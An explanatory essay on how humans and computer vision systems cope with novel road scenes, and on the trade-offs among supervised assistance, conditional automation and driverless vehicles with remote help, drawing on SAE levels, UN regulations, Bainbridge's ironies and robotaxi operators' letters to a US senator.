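# How people and machines see novel scenes, and how to divide control between them

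## What a novel scene is, and the ways to divide control

A novel scene is one whose content, arrangement or viewing conditions the observer has rarely or never encountered before. The observer may be a person or a computer vision system, which is software that extracts a description of the world from camera images. Both learn to see from experience, and both eventually encounter something their experience does not cover. Many cars now carry both, so engineers and regulators must decide which should drive when the scene is new. Pilots and radiologists face similar problems, but most of the evidence comes from road vehicles.

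### How a vision model learns

A vision model turns an image into a description, which may be a single label such as "bicycle", a box around each object, or a label for every pixel. Engineers train the model on a large set of images labeled with the right answers, rather than writing its rules by hand. The training procedure runs the images through the model, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model gets most of the training images right. Engineers hope it will do as well on images outside the training set.

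Whether a trained model works on new images depends on where those images come from. In statistics, a distribution assigns a probability to each possible pair of image and label. In daytime photographs of city streets, parked cars are likely, snowdrifts are unlikely, and aeroplanes on the road almost never appear. The usual mathematical guarantees for training hold only when new images come from the same distribution as the training images. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs systematically from the training data.

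For road scenes, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a "corner case" as an observation x with correct label y for which P(x, y) ≈ 0 under the training data. The definition doesn't consider whether the scene is dangerous or whether people would find it odd. Older lists of corner cases start from human intuition and can be wrong as a result. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, count a rush-hour jam as an anomaly. Schmidt and colleagues object to a similar entry in another list because BMW's and Daimler's automated driving systems operate only in traffic jams. The data-based definition also implies that engineers can remove novelty case by case, for example by adding foggy images to the training set so that fog is no longer a corner case.

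### Three kinds of novelty

Suppose a car turns west at sunset and the low sun washes out most of the camera image. The vehicle ahead is an ordinary hatchback, like thousands in the training data, and only its appearance has changed. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes but the probability of each label given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. Fog, snow and a dirty lens also cause covariate shift, and they tend to affect the whole image.

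A scene can also be novel because it contains something unfamiliar. Breitenstein and colleagues give the example of a bear in the middle of a residential street. The light, the houses and the asphalt look as they did in training, but one patch of the image contains something for which the model has no label, so P(y) ≈ 0. Many recognition models choose from a fixed list of labels, and may label the bear a dog or a pedestrian, or leave it unmarked as background.

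When a police officer in a junction waves traffic through a red light, the picture is clear and the training data contain plenty of people in uniform and red lights, but the right action has changed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving, includes a similar case, in which an officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. The right action can also change at a junction where roadworks signs stand among the permanent ones.

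Definitions based on images and labels work poorly for such arrangements. Schmidt and colleagues count a familiar object in an unusual place as a corner case only for a model whose output depends on location. They also concede that some situations require different behaviour rather than better perception, as when a driver slows beside parked cars because a child might step out. Their method works on single images, and they leave events that happen over time to later work.

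*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some authors use the term OOD only for classes of object absent from training, while others also include shifts of style, context or setting. The wider sense suits driving better, because hitting a car hidden by glare is as dangerous as hitting a bear that the system was never trained to recognize.

Rarity and novelty overlap but are not the same. The long tail is the large set of event types that are each rare but that drivers collectively meet often. If there were ten thousand such types, and each occurred once in ten million kilometres, a fleet would meet one of them every thousand kilometres. Some of these events will appear once or twice in the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test set for models that handle both images and text, separates "hard samples", which lie in the sparse part of the training distribution, from samples outside it.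 Collecting more ordinary data will gradually help with hard samples, but it may never supply samples from outside the distribution.

### Why the term fits machines better than people

Whether an image is OOD depends on the model's training set, so when that set is known, the question has an answer, at least in principle. Researchers long tested models on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage. These photographs were OOD for models trained only on ImageNet, a curated collection of mostly clean photographs. They are not OOD for models trained on LAION, a vast collection gathered from the web, because the web is already full of blurred and noisy pictures, as *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows. Li and colleagues built a replacement from deliberately bizarre distortions and compared the sets by the features that a neural network extracts from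 them. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new set, with larger numbers meaning less similarity. These distances show only how much the sets differ from LAION, not whether their images are OOD, and Li and colleagues grant that rigorous measurement would need a sharper definition of both sets than anyone has for distortions of this sort.

No one can draw up the corresponding inventory for a person. People have no finite, controlled training set, only a lifetime of varied experience, and for that reason Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose to grade images by how difficult people find them instead. Take the bear again. A driver who has never met one on a street has probably seen bears in zoos and films, and large dogs on streets. Does the bear lie outside her experience? There seems to be no fact that would settle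 it. "Novel", said of a person, can only mean "seldom or never met", and an experimenter has to guess at it. (Outsiders often have to guess about a commercial driving system too, where the manufacturer keeps its training data private.)

### From seeing to acting

Engineers have traditionally built automated driving systems as a chain of components. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones as perception, prediction, planning and control. If we split perception into sensing and recognition, and call the last component action, there are five steps. The example of the officer at the red light goes through them as follows.

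1. Sensing: the cameras record the junction, and other sensors measure distances.
2. Recognition: the software marks a red traffic light, a person standing in the road and two cars waiting on the side street. All of this is correct.
3. Prediction: the software forecasts that the person will stay roughly where she is and that the two cars will remain stopped. This is correct as well.
4. Planning: the light is red, so the plan is to halt at the line.
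5. Action: the brakes bring the car to a smooth stop.

The car is now blocking the lane that the officer is trying to clear, even though the software hasn't mislabelled anything. To do better, the software would have to pick out the officer's gesture, connect it with this lane rather than the next one, and give it priority over the traffic light.

Glare and the bear cause failures earlier in the chain. Glare disrupts sensing and recognition. The system cannot recognize the bear, and without a label it has little basis for predicting where the animal will go. The planner may not need the label, though, because any large obstacle in the lane is a reason to brake. Correctly recognizing every object is therefore not enough for the right action, and sometimes it is not necessary.

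In their survey, Yu and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in automated driving is moving from perception to reasoning. For example, when a ball rolls into the road, a good driver infers that a child may follow. Part of their evidence is a 2020 analysis of "planning discrepancy" and "prediction discrepancy" in reports by Waymo and Cruise, two developers of driverless taxis. That evidence is old for such a fast-moving field, and they acknowledge that perception remains unsolved and that weak reasoning can make perception errors worse. Some newer systems replace the chain with a single network that maps camera images directly to a path. The officer is still a problem for such a network because a red light means stop in nearly all of its training examples.

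### Trading and sharing control

If the machine cannot work out what to do, perhaps a person can, and the two then need a way to divide the work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines, draws the basic distinction between traded and shared control. The person and computer work on the same task in both, but at different times in traded control and at the same time in shared control.

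Traded control needs handovers, which either the person or the machine can start. For example, a driver presses a button to engage the automation, while automatic emergency braking engages itself and overrides the driver. Shared control in a car most often means haptic shared control, in which the machine applies forces that the driver can feel and override, for instance on the steering wheel. In blended shared control, a computer combines the driver's commands with the machine's before they reach the wheels, so the driver no longer controls the wheels directly.

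People often use "shared control" for any system in which a person still has a role. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) want to reserve the term for tasks that either the person or the machine could, under the right conditions, perform alone. A collision warning does not qualify, because the machine only advises and the person does all the acting. The computer that keeps an unstable military aircraft in the air does not qualify either, because no pilot could do that job unaided. In a car with a haptic steering wheel and adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car in front), the driver shares control of the steering with the machine and trades control of the speed.

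### The SAE levels

The most widely used scheme for dividing the driving task is SAE International's, which has six levels. They differ in who moves the vehicle, who watches the road and responds to it, and who is the fallback, meaning the one who must act when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was built for.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watches the road and responds | Fallback | Conditions |
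|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system (system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The steps that matter most for novel scenes are from Level 2 to Level 3, where the machine takes over watching the road, and from Level 3 to Level 4, where it also takes over the fallback. At Level 2 the driver should already have seen the officer and can press the accelerator. At Level 3 she may have been looking at something else, so the system has to send a takeover request (SAE International's term is "request to intervene") and keep driving for at least several seconds while she returns to the task. At Level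 4 nobody in the car needs to do anything.

These levels record what the manufacturer intends. No test can establish them, and SAE International stresses that a higher number does not mean a better system. A Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback. A level therefore identifies who is supposed to deal with a novel scene, but not how well they will do it. The scheme also assigns each part of the task to either the person or the machine, so it is awkward to apply when both push on the steering wheel at once. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between what the scheme offers and what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers need from it, but also found that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

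SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" loosely, because lawyers, engineers and the public mean different things by it. For example, a driver using Level 2 automation might have her hands in her lap and still have to watch the road.

The conditions in the last column make up the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the system is designed to work. One example in the standard is a system for slow motorway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The domain differs from the training distribution, though the two are easy to confuse. The manufacturer chooses the domain, partly for commercial reasons, while the distribution depends on what the data happen to contain. A bear on a sunny street in a mapped city can be well within the domain even if the training data contain little or nothing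 like it.

When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition without help. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash, perhaps on the hard shoulder or in the middle of the lane. A person elsewhere may then get it moving again. In remote assistance, that person gives the vehicle information or advice while it continues to drive itself. For example, a car might stop for an object that seems too large to drive over. The remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes in real time. SAE International does not count this as driving automation.

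### Three positions

One camp would keep a driver in the vehicle to watch the road and make the decisions, no matter how much the machine helps with steering and speed. A second would remove the driver and have the vehicle handle what it can, stop when it can't, and get help from a remote person. The third would have the driver and the machine use the same controls at the same time, so that the driver can feel what the machine is doing and overrule it by pushing harder.

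Much of the disagreement over these arrangements is about facts. The case for a human driver is stronger if people still recognise unusual images better than machines do, and if they cope better with rare events on real roads. A driverless vehicle with remote help depends on whether the machine can detect scenes it can't handle, because otherwise it won't stop or call for help. Any arrangement with a handover, whether to someone in the driver's seat or to a remote driver, depends on whether that person can take over soon enough. Shared steering is worthwhile only if the person and the machine do better together than either would alone. That is far from guaranteed, because neither can correct the other when both misread the same scene.

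## The case for keeping a driver in charge

People who want to keep a driver in charge usually start by comparing what people and machines do well. The classic comparison comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) recounts the six advantages the report gave people over the machines of the day. People could detect faint lights and sounds, perceive patterns, improvise, store large amounts of information for years and recall the relevant part, reason inductively, and exercise judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, precisely and forcefully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

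On a literal reading, designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to a person. The machine would then hold a car in its lane for three hours, and the driver would work out what a police officer wants at a red light.

Some of the list is out of date, since a cheap disk now stores more than anyone can remember. Fitts and his colleagues warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The case for a driver rests on improvisation and judgement, where people have kept their advantage longest. Critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods object that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because automating part of a job changes the part that remains. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation, and argue that it makes little sense to automate something that a person does better. But the list leaves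 out tasks that neither people nor machines do well, which may include handling an emergency in a novel scene.

### Judgement under uncertainty

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided skilled work into three levels, which he called skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. Missy Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University, added expertise as a fourth. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives a driving example of each. Keeping between the lane lines is a skill, which practice makes almost automatic. Stopping at a stop sign follows a stored rule. If a bush hides most of the sign, the driver needs knowledge to work out what it is before applying the rule. Expertise is for cases with no clear rule, such as a junction where several signs contradict one another.

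Uncertainty rises with each level, and Cummings argues that machine learning gets weaker as uncertainty rises. A vision model builds its description from the bottom up, using sensor data. People also work from the top down, using expectation to fill in what they can't see. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver infers where the hidden part runs. One of Cummings's examples is a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a tractor-trailer. The truck's driver backed up slowly, expecting the shuttle to do the same, and the vehicles collided. The shuttle couldn't reverse, so the collision wasn't purely a failure of reasoning.

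Cummings's 2021 claim that machine learning "fundamentally lacks" top-down reasoning now looks too strong, because carmakers are moving to models that combine vision, language and action, and these can make some use of context. In *Q&A* (2026), a Physics Today interview published in September, she makes a different complaint: neural networks can give different answers to the same question, and people in transport and medicine underestimate how often the answer will be wrong. She also describes a couple of hundred track tests in which cars in hands-free mode approached an inflatable pedestrian at 40 mph. One system now on the market could not reliably detect it. This is a good reason to distrust that system but weak evidence for her theory, because a pedestrian crossing the road is a very ordinary hazard.

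### Why more data may not be enough

Collecting more examples of rare scenes may not fix a weakness in handling them. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, shows why with a short calculation (Koopman, 2018). He compares two worlds where a car meets a dangerous surprise of some kind once every million miles.

- With 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and engineers can hope to fix them all.
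- With 100,000 kinds, each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The same billion miles reveals only about 1 per cent of them. Fixing every one raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how many kinds of surprise occur on the road. The calculation also assumes that each fix works for only one kind. If training on a bear in the road also helped with a cow or a sofa, the billion miles would achieve much more. The argument therefore depends partly on how well vision models generalise.

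Koopman gives some reasons to doubt that self-driving cars generalise well enough. In a 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, and the car may go once she has crossed. If the person is a construction worker holding a sign on a movable pole, the car must wait until he turns it round. Koopman thinks that catching enough such cases is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all. In a 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he also noted that old test miles may lose their value, because each software update or change in the surroundings can invalidate earlier testing.

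The long tail of rare situations is a reason to keep a person available, but that person could help remotely instead of driving. Koopman wants remote assistants, and in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) he calls it impracticable to solve all the edge cases by training. Those who prefer a driver in the car can reply that she needs no radio link and, if she has been watching, no briefing on what has just happened.

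### Supervised driver assistance

Supervised driver assistance, Level 2 in SAE International's scheme, requires the driver to watch the road all the time. Suppose the car is steering and holding its speed on a motorway, and a lorry has broken down in its lane. The driver must notice the lorry and override the car by braking or steering round it, even if the car has shown no sign of trouble.

Under UN Regulation 171, which covers these systems, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must monitor the road constantly. The car must also monitor the driver. If she looks away for more than a few seconds, it must prompt her to look back, then warn her more insistently, and bring itself to a stop if she still does not respond. These warnings concern her attention rather than the lorry, and the regulation guarantees no minimum warning before a hazard because she is supposed to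 be watching for it.

Regulators are letting cars do more but requiring closer monitoring of the driver. In January 2026 a UN working party, GRVA, endorsed amendments that let the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) says she may take her hands off the wheel for this on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere. The council calls the technology risky. At GRVA, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that the new freedoms might bring assistance too close to automated driving. An April proposal to GRVA (2026) would also let cars omit reminders to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

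### Conditional automation

With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may be answering email when the lorry comes into view, and she does not have to look up unless the car sends a takeover request.

UN Regulation 157 governs the motorway version of this arrangement, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h. The car must keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two kinds of evidence, such as blinking and head movements, from the last 30 seconds. After asking the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. If a collision is imminent, the car must take emergency action on its own.

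Conditional automation therefore uses the driver's judgement only if the car detects a problem early enough to request it. If the car mistakes the stationary lorry for open road, it sends no request, and she has no reason to look up. Supervised assistance relies instead on her watching the road throughout, though she may not need to intervene for hours.

China is writing similar duties into law. Its mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over (Qazinform, *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*). The system must also drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human driver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

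Very few people can buy a car with Level 3 automation. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 but left it out of the updated S-Class and EQS, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The system first worked only in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later at up to 95 km/h. BMW has also dropped its version from the updated 7 Series, citing weak demand, though Padeanu (2026) notes in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that development continues. The price probably reduced demand. TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă* puts BMW's Level 3 option at €6,000, for use at up to 60 km/h. A supervised package that works hands-free at up to 130 km/h costs €1,450 on the iX3. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) that Stellantis shelved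 its system before it reached the market.

In December 2025 China approved two Level 3 models, from Changan and BAIC, for specified roads at up to 50 and 80 km/h (UA.News, *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*). Designated operators run them, and private buyers apparently cannot get one (新浪汽车, *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售*, 2026). Volkswagen has a permit for road tests in China and hopes to start deliveries in the second half of 2027. BYD has permission to test at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). None of these companies was offering private buyers a new Level 3 car at the end of 2026. Mercedes-Benz is still working on a version for speeds of up to 130 km/h but has given no date.

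### Bainbridge's ironies

The main objection to both arrangements predates them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at process plants and aircraft cockpits and found that designers often automated tasks because they thought operators unreliable, yet left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators therefore faced the hardest cases, and the automation had made them less able to cope.

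Bainbridge argued that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors may become an inexperienced one. An operator who takes over from automation must also first work out the present state of the process, which they would already know if they had been controlling it by hand. And people are bad at watching for rare events. Better automation makes these problems worse because it gives operators less practice and less reason to pay attention. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

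The evidence for lost skill is weaker than its reputation suggests. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found in a flight simulator that short-haul pilots, who land more often, had better manual skills than long-haul pilots. But the two groups flew different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Examples of lost attention on the road are easier to find. In October 2025 a Changan car using driver assistance ran into a broken-down semi-trailer on a Chinese expressway and killed a family of three. The car had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver had taken his hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators blamed over-reliance and distraction, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. Bainbridge's argument suggests that the designers deserve more of the blame, because a system that works nearly all the time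 teaches people to rely on it.

Defenders of keeping a driver in charge have three replies, the first of which is to monitor the driver more closely. Cummings says that cars which rely on a driver must find ways to measure the driver's attention, since brain activity in her simulator study dropped after about 20 minutes even when people were doing the driving. But a camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't establish that the driver has understood the scene. Monitoring also doesn't help much if the car has no good response when it finds the driver inattentive. Riender Happee of Delft University of Technology, in Robohub's *Split-second decisions* (2017), was already close to concluding that the car must always be able to cope if the driver does not take over. That is sensible, but such a car no longer needs the driver as its fallback and is close to Level 4.

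Another reply is training, which Bainbridge herself recommended. Airlines can send pilots back to a simulator to practise rare emergencies. Car owners have no comparable routine, although Global Times reports that China's new standard strengthens the provisions on informing and training users.

The most convincing reply is to automate less. Cummings separates safety features, such as blind-spot warnings and automatic braking, from convenience features that control the speed or overtake for the driver. She considers the safety features essential but has doubts about the convenience features. With only the safety features, drivers keep steering, so they stay in practice and know what is around them, while the machine monitors for lapses. Monitoring is repetitive, and Fitts and his colleagues thought machines did repetitive work better than people.

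Carmakers are mostly going the other way. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot let drivers look away, but only on a few roads where surprises were scarce. The company now favours a system that changes lanes, handles junctions and responds to traffic lights in cities, but that drivers must supervise throughout. On city streets they are much more likely to meet roadworks or a police officer directing traffic, and they will have had less practice at driving.

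## The case for driverless vehicles with remote help

Companies that run driverless vehicles accept Bainbridge's complaint that people make poor standby drivers, and they conclude that a vehicle should never need one. It must be able to reach a safe state unaided whenever it can't go on. A person can then still contribute judgement, without having to watch constantly or hurry. A driver who looks up from her email to find a broken-down lorry ahead has a few seconds to understand the scene and act. A remote assistant who sees the same lorry through the cameras of a car that has already stopped can take half a minute, and if he is slow, the passengers arrive late.

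The most detailed accounts of remote help are letters that seven companies sent to Edward Markey, a US senator, in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote on behalf of Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, that if no assistant answers a request, "the safety of the truck should not be affected", because it can pull off the freeway by itself. Ryan McNamara, head of operations at the robotaxi company Waymo, told Markey that the car's own system is responsible for avoiding collisions and that requests for help play no part in it. The companies offer little evidence of their own that standby drivers perform badly, and they have a commercial reason to prefer vehicles without them.

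### How remote assistance works

Suppose a driverless car has stopped at a red light while a police officer waves traffic through, and its software can't determine whether her signal applies to its lane. The car sends a request for help. Waymo's cars do this whenever more context might be useful, even if they could confidently proceed. Nobody at Waymo watches the cars to spot trouble. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question, and the car remains in control of the driving while it waits. McNamara says that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. Cars from Motional, another robotaxi developer, typically come to a safe stop first, then send a description of the situation and a plan for getting past it.

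Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows its assistants what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and the car's planned next move. Motional's assistants get data from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin. Waymo's assistants get camera feeds and other sensor data, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. Others are for a path around an obstacle. An assistant at Motional can approve the car's plan or suggest a different one, for example two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. In the case of the officer, the assistant might only have to confirm that she is waving this lane through.

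The car then checks the answer against its sensor data and may reject, adjust or delay it. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check should work well against physical dangers such as cyclists, which the car can detect itself. It offers much less protection when the assistant misunderstands the scene, because the car asked for help only when it could not interpret the scene on its own. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on an assistant's wrong answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' letters.

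If the connection fails, Waymo's cars look for somewhere to pull over. If an assistant can't solve the problem, Motional leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and may send someone to it. A stationary car can still be in other people's way. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer needed nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off a car's automation and drive it into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). An ambulance took another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

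### Staffing and delays

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although some of the cars will be parked or charging. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

The ratio is a poor guide to how often the cars need help. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds, the same staff could handle a request every three miles. The true rate may be far lower, but all seven companies declined to disclose it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen. Motional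 disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent by 2026, but those shares don't show how many requests there are. Markey has a good case for demanding the rate, because without it outsiders can't tell how much of the judgement still comes from people.

The companies were more open about delays. The table combines their letters with figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained afterwards.

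| Company | Can a remote person move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Only to clear a fast lane, at 2 mph | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

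Waymo's figures are medians and cover only the time a message spends in transit. A full answer, including the assistant's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds".

Delay matters far more in remote driving than in remote assistance. If a remote driver is steering a car at 30 mph over a link with a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the car travels nearly 7 metres between the moment its camera records a child stepping out and the moment a command to brake could arrive, even if the driver reacts instantly. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Its report still treats a slow link as a danger to any car that suddenly gets into trouble, which would be right if the car had to wait for advice before braking, but the companies deny that it does. The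 report also points out, more convincingly, that a car without a link may not find a safe place to stop.

### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla's remote operators can give advice, change the car's path or destination, nudge it forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it. Tesla told Markey that an operator can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, with the same delay as before, the car would travel about 2 metres before a command arrived. Tesla says remote driving is meant for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

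Remote driving may matter more for the Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. No passenger could take over, and a police officer could not simply get in and drive it into a garage. The Cybercab entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On the same day, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal standards.

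Waymo describes its approach as advice rather than control, but it has built one exception. A specially trained assistant can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is on the hard shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and checked, among other things, that its assistants were not driving. Waymo (2025) published the favourable result. The audit used an industry consortium's definitions, and Aurora says it led the work on those definitions. Other operators make more use of remote driving. Changing Lanes reports that Baidu and WeRide use it in China.

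### What a fleet can learn

Driverless operators also argue that a fleet learns faster than any person. Suppose an event happens once every million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every 83 years, while a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would encounter it five times a week.

The fleet improves only if those encounters lead to better software. The car has to record the event, and engineers have to find the recording, decide what the car should have done, retrain or rewrite the software, test it and send it to every vehicle. Assistants can supply some of the right answers. Motional uses path plans that its assistants have reviewed as training data, which may make similar requests unnecessary later. Updates can also reach the whole fleet quickly, whereas a human driver who learns something from a near miss has no such way of passing it on.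 When Waymo reported a fault in its cars' behaviour around school buses in December 2025, all the affected vehicles already had new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

But the comparison leaves out what people know before they start driving. A driver who has never seen a bear on a street still knows to keep away from it. The fleet's advantage also shrinks as events get rarer. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each kind occurs once in 100 billion miles. The fleet would still meet about five surprises a week, but it would meet any particular kind only about once every 385 years, on average.

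### Events no vehicle has met

Engineers use simulation to produce situations the fleet has rarely or never encountered. The simpler method starts with a recording of a real drive. Engineers rebuild the scene in software and vary it, so that a cyclist arrives a second earlier, the road is wet or a parked van hides the crossing. One near miss can yield thousands of these test cases, and the driving software steers a simulated car through each one. Because the software's choices affect what happens next, the simulator has to work out how other road users would respond and what the car's sensors would detect.

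A newer method uses a world model, a neural network trained on large amounts of video to predict how a scene will continue. An engineer might ask for a bear on a residential street at dusk, and the model would generate the images a car's cameras would record as it approached. Engineers can use such scenes to test or train the driving software. But the scenes have to be realistic in the ways that matter for driving. If every simulated bear walks away from the car, the software may learn that bears always do. Engineers also have to think of including a bear, or generate enough random variations that one appears.

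Some driving models reason in language to try to handle unfamiliar events as they happen. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a vast number of images and texts, most of them unrelated to driving. They then train it on recorded drives, often with written explanations of what the driver did and why. On the road, the model takes in camera images, writes a short chain of reasoning and produces a path for the next few seconds.

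For the officer at the red light, the text might state that a police officer is standing in the junction, that she is beckoning to this lane, that her signals override the traffic light, and that the car should move forward slowly. The model generates each statement from the images and the earlier statements, and the path from all of them. The rule about police signals appears in driving manuals, so the model could have learned it from text even if no car in the fleet had ever met an officer at a red light.

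This would supply some of the top-down reasoning that Cummings found missing from machine learning. But the model can misread the officer's gesture and then reason correctly from that mistake. It can also write a sensible explanation but produce a path that doesn't follow from it, because training it to explain well doesn't guarantee that the explanation determines the path. Generating text also takes time, and a moving car must react quickly.

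### Fixing the last surprise

Critics object that each fix handles only the problem that prompted it. Koopman expects people to keep a role in how these vehicles behave "for the foreseeable future", according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. Waymo's trouble with roadworks supports the critics. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and in May others drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo updated the software in June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Lane closures are common, so the long tail of rare events can't be the whole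 explanation.

The operators' best reply is that they can narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which their cars may drive, until they have a fix that works. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo had no permanent fix, but that same day it used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). No regulator could keep every human driver who misjudges floods off those roads that quickly.

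In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 areas. Its cars kept running on other streets.

Limiting where and in what conditions the cars drive works when a danger is tied to a known place or can be forecast. It helps much less with an officer directing traffic, who may appear at any junction. Waymo also found that its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and it had to correct the software because changing the map would not have solved the problem.

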